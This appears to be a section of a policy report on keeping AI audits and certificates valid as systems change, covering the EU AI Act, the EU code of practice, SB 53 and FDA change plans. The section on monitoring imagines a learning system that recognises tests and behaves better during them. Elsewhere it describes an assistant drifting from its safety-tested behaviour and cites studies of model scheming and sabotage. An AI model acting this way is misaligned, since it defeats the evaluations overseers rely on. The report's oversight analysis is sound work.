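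Attackers can also improve. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to sell them without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". A maker assesses this when the product goes on sale and reassesses it only after a substantial modification. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that an AI agent could find a flaw the week after the assessment for about 100 dollars per attempt, leaving a valid certificate on an unsafe product. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops such agents for attack and defence, and so has an interest in concluding that companies need them. The law also requires makers to keep fixing flaws after the sale, so buyers don't depend on the certificate alone.

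Even quarterly audits can be out of date for most of the year. If important changes arrive at random about once a month, an audit describes the running system for about a month on average. A company that audits once a year would have a current audit for about one month in twelve, and one that audits quarterly would have one for just under four. To do better, auditors have to respond to changes rather than follow a fixed schedule.

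### Audit findings that expire

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes three kinds of checks for the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would review governance, safety culture and other things that change slowly once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor configuration and the model's everyday behaviour, which can change at any time, and raise an alert when the system departs from what the auditors certified.

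Each certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. It would also define a material change, one large enough to require a new review. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until the review was complete. The certificate is similar to the evidence register in the previous section, except that an outside auditor decides whether the evidence still applies.

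The proposal depends on how a material change is defined, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed definition for AI. Financial auditors have thresholds for which errors matter, but no comparable threshold exists for changes in a model's capabilities. A strict definition could lead to a certificate being suspended every week, while a loose one would let the short-answer instruction that Anthropic withdrew from Claude Code pass without review.

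The proposal also grades audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the 40-odd authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain work if companies adopted the scheme.

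### Auditors inside the company

An internal auditor checks a company's controls and reports to its board rather than to the managers who run those controls. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that such auditors could follow a changing system more closely than outsiders, because they work within the company's security arrangements and can see whether a promised repair was made.

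Industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so roughly three releases would fall between annual audits. Auditors can complete a narrower review in six to eight weeks, but even that can be too slow. A six-week review that began when Anthropic made the first of three harmful changes to Claude Code would have ended on 15 April, after the company had undone two of them and a day before it introduced the third.

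In a continuous audit, software collects evidence and tests controls all the time. For the refund agent, it might compare the live instructions with the approved version every hour and check that every payment above 200 dollars has an employee's approval. This reveals problems sooner, and engineers don't have to gather the same logs for each new audit.

Engineers have to build and maintain this monitoring, which is expensive, and internal auditors often lack the skills to run it. The system also collects large amounts of sensitive data, which makes it a target. Its tools need auditing too, as do the tools used to audit them. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for logging, access controls and similar systems, alongside periodic audits by people. Interviews and document requests for these audits take safety staff away from their work, and staff who are audited too often may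 tire of it.

Documents are a poor substitute for these checks. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known flaws unpatched. It could have done well in a governance audit while attackers were already able to get in.

### What the law counts as a change

**The EU AI Act** imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used for recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. Paying refunds is not on the list, so the shop could change its refund agent in any way without triggering a reassessment under these rules. But a tool that ranks the shop's job applicants would be high-risk.

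The company responsible for such a tool, which the Act calls the provider, must assess whether it meets the requirements before selling it. The Act as passed in 2024 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the tool's intended purpose. For a recruitment tool, the provider normally does the assessment itself, although national authorities can challenge its judgement. If the shop substantially modifies the tool, the shop becomes the provider and takes on these duties.

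Providers must also follow a written plan for monitoring the tool after its release. Amendments in 2026 removed the Commission's duty to adopt a binding template for that plan, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

None of these duties applies to the recruitment tool yet. They will apply to recruitment and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set these later dates, lists late technical standards and national preparations among the reasons for the delay. The Commission planned to issue guidelines on substantial modification in 2026, according to the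 European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and was still working on them in June.

**The EU code of practice** for general-purpose models (2025) is voluntary. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and a few large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons and loss of control over an AI. Companies that sign must report to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined this justification. Possible causes include further training, access to new tools, a new pattern of use, a serious incident, or a discovery that casts doubt on the original tests. If the companies are making the change, they must finish the new assessment before release. They must also update the reports for their most capable models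 at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

The code therefore covers some of the lapses that happen while the product stays the same. It also requires companies to make specific people responsible for checking that their risk management works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates this role from owning the risks, monitoring them and overseeing the whole process, so that people other than those running a safeguard also check that it works.

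**California's SB 53**, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report when they deploy a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. These larger developers decide what counts as a substantial modification, but must publish how they decide. They must also review their safety framework every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

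**US medical device rules** let a manufacturer get changes approved in advance. The manufacturer's application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and their risks. For example, the manufacturer of a program that reads chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, on condition that it still detects at least 90 percent of tumours. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without another application. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

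This law also guards against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. A company seeking clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one must use the version the FDA originally authorised, not one updated under a plan.

| Rule | What triggers reassessment | Who judges the change | What evidence is due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | The provider, subject to challenge by authorities | A new conformity assessment |
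| EU code of practice | Reason to think the case for accepting the risks no longer holds; six months for the most capable models | The model's developer, which reports to the AI Office | A new risk assessment and an updated report |
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer, by criteria that large developers must publish | A public report, with risk assessments from large developers |
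| US device plans | A significant change outside the approved plan | The FDA approves the plan; the manufacturer judges whether a change fits it | Tests under the plan, or a new application |

The EU AI Act also exempts changes planned in advance, but for a recruitment tool no regulator has to approve the plan first. Schnurr points out that a provider can choose how broadly to define its first assessment. The more future changes it lists, the fewer will count as substantial modifications. The provider still has to show that the tool would meet the requirements after each change, but it makes that assessment itself.

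### A prompt edit, a silent update and a learning agent

Suppose the recruitment tool's maker adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to prefer applicants who can start immediately. This small edit could put people with long notice periods at a disadvantage. Schnurr's list of changes that could affect a system's compliance includes revised prompts that unlock new abilities. This edit adds no ability, so the maker would have to ask whether it changes the tool's accuracy or its treatment of different groups. A maker who sees it as a minor wording change may never check.

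If the shop edits the refund agent's instructions instead, none of the four rules requires a reassessment. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover the agent, and the shop has changed neither a frontier model nor a medical device.

A silent model update is harder to handle because the company that changes the model may not be the one that must assess the effects. The maker of the recruitment tool must reassess it if an unplanned update affects compliance, but first has to learn that the supplier has changed the model. Schnurr finds that the AI Act contains little on how companies along the supply chain should notify each other. The Act does require the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and help the suppliers will provide. The maker could use that agreement to demand notice of every update and continued access to the old version for comparison.

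The supplier also has duties, but they concern different harms. The EU code and SB 53 would require it to look for dangers such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. A new model could easily pass those assessments and still rank older applicants lower or give in to customers who insist on refunds.

An agent that learns in use may never reach an obvious point for retesting. The European Commission's *Article 43* reproduces the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Someone still has to notice when learning changes the system in ways the provider didn't specify.

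The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that updates its weights after each conversation. Users occasionally object, usually for legitimate reasons, when it refuses a request. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to refuse less, and the results of its original safety test no longer reflect how it behaves. This happens without an attacker or a new release from the developer.

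According to the article, the most capable models did not yet learn from users at scale in this way as of January 2026. But the refund studies showed that agents already save notes and skills that change how they behave. A developer can delete a bad note more easily than remove bad behavior learned in the weights, but either can appear without a new version number. The shop's agent could write 50 notes about keeping customers happy, and no one might consider it a different system.

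| Change | Recruitment tool under the EU AI Act | Supplier's model under the EU code and SB 53 | US medical device | Refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its developer edits the prompt | Reassessment if the edit is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | No trigger, because the model stays the same | Planned tests, or a new application if the effect could be significant | No trigger |
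| The supplier silently updates the model | The same test, but the maker may not know about the update | A trigger only if the supplier considers the change material or substantial | The same test, with the same problem of finding out | No trigger |
| It learns in use | No reassessment within limits set in advance | No clear trigger for a customer's notes | A plan can cover automatic updates if it specifies them and their tests | No trigger |

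The refund agent therefore falls outside all four rules. That may be reasonable, since bad refunds mostly cost the shop its own money. The gaps in the recruitment column are more worrying because the people harmed are job applicants, who cannot tell that the tool has changed.

Schnurr suggests periodically reassessing whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. The Oxford article proposes a limit on how far a learning system may move from its tested state, with an automatic retest if it exceeds that limit. The shop could use its 1 percent limit on excessive refund requests this way, but nobody has a comparable measure for everything a model does.

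The article also suggests separating the parts that keep a system safe from the parts that learn. Researchers don't know how to do this reliably within a single model. The shop already has a simple version of this separation, because nothing the agent learns can alter the check in the refund tool's code.

### Would frequent reviews slow down urgent fixes?

A company that discovers fraud on Friday evening should not have to leave the hole open until an auditor returns on Monday. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions late on a Sunday to limit its flattery, waiting for a full reassessment would have prolonged the harm. Schnurr warns that a broad definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems at all. (The think tank CERRE published Schnurr's paper with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest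 in a narrow definition.)

Existing rules partly address this objection. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, a software repair can count as maintenance if it doesn't affect compliance, and a company need not repeat tests of anything the change didn't affect. Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act distinguishes updates by whether they introduce new risks, or greater ones than the original assessment anticipated. A patch that only fixes a vulnerability would therefore need no new assessment.

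It is hard to be sure that a patch closes one hole without opening another. OpenSSH's maintainers approved a crash fix in 43 minutes, and it helped create a new vulnerability in Red Hat's version. A sensible rule would let a company switch off a tool or tighten a limit at once, but require tests within days of any fix that adds or rewrites code. The shop could stop all refunds on Friday evening, write a better check over the weekend, and test it before turning refunds back on.

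### Monitoring that misses the problem

Automated monitoring can miss a problem for months while reporting that all is well. It detects only what somebody thought to measure. A system that learns in use could also come to recognise tests and behave better during them. If it learns from the tests too, frequent testing could train it to pass without making it safer.

Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping some tests secret, forbidding companies to train on them, and confirming that the tested system matches the one customers use. They also recommend that people keep looking for unexpected failures without a fixed script. The Oxford article expresses the hope that researchers will eventually be able to check whether the mechanisms behind a model's refusals survive each update. Such checks could reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes, but no mature tools exist for them.

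For the refund agent, the best protection against a misleading monitor is to measure the harm in more than one way. The shop can compare the agent's records with the money that left the shop's bank account.

### What outsiders are allowed to see

Auditors can't confirm much about a system they aren't allowed to examine. AI companies have good reason to protect model weights and details of their defences, since a thief could misuse either. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few auditors read sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it.

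Several reviews have worked within such limits. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. Anthropic supplied written answers, interviews and a checklist of its assumptions, and METR judged where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. For a study of scheming, OpenAI gave Apollo Research temporary, restricted access to the written reasoning of its models o3 and o4-mini. METR also reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous, using only documents.

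These reviews show that companies will share some sensitive evidence, but each covered a particular report, method or set of models. None involved keeping a certificate up to date as a product changed. The closest working examples come from other fields. Companies with information security certificates must keep their controls working between inspections, and aviation companies must apply to amend their approvals when changes mean they no longer meet the requirements.

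A permanent audit would also make it harder for auditors to stay independent. An auditor who needs the company's data every day and hopes to renew the contract has more to lose from writing an unfavorable report than one who visits once. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't leave them dependent on those companies.
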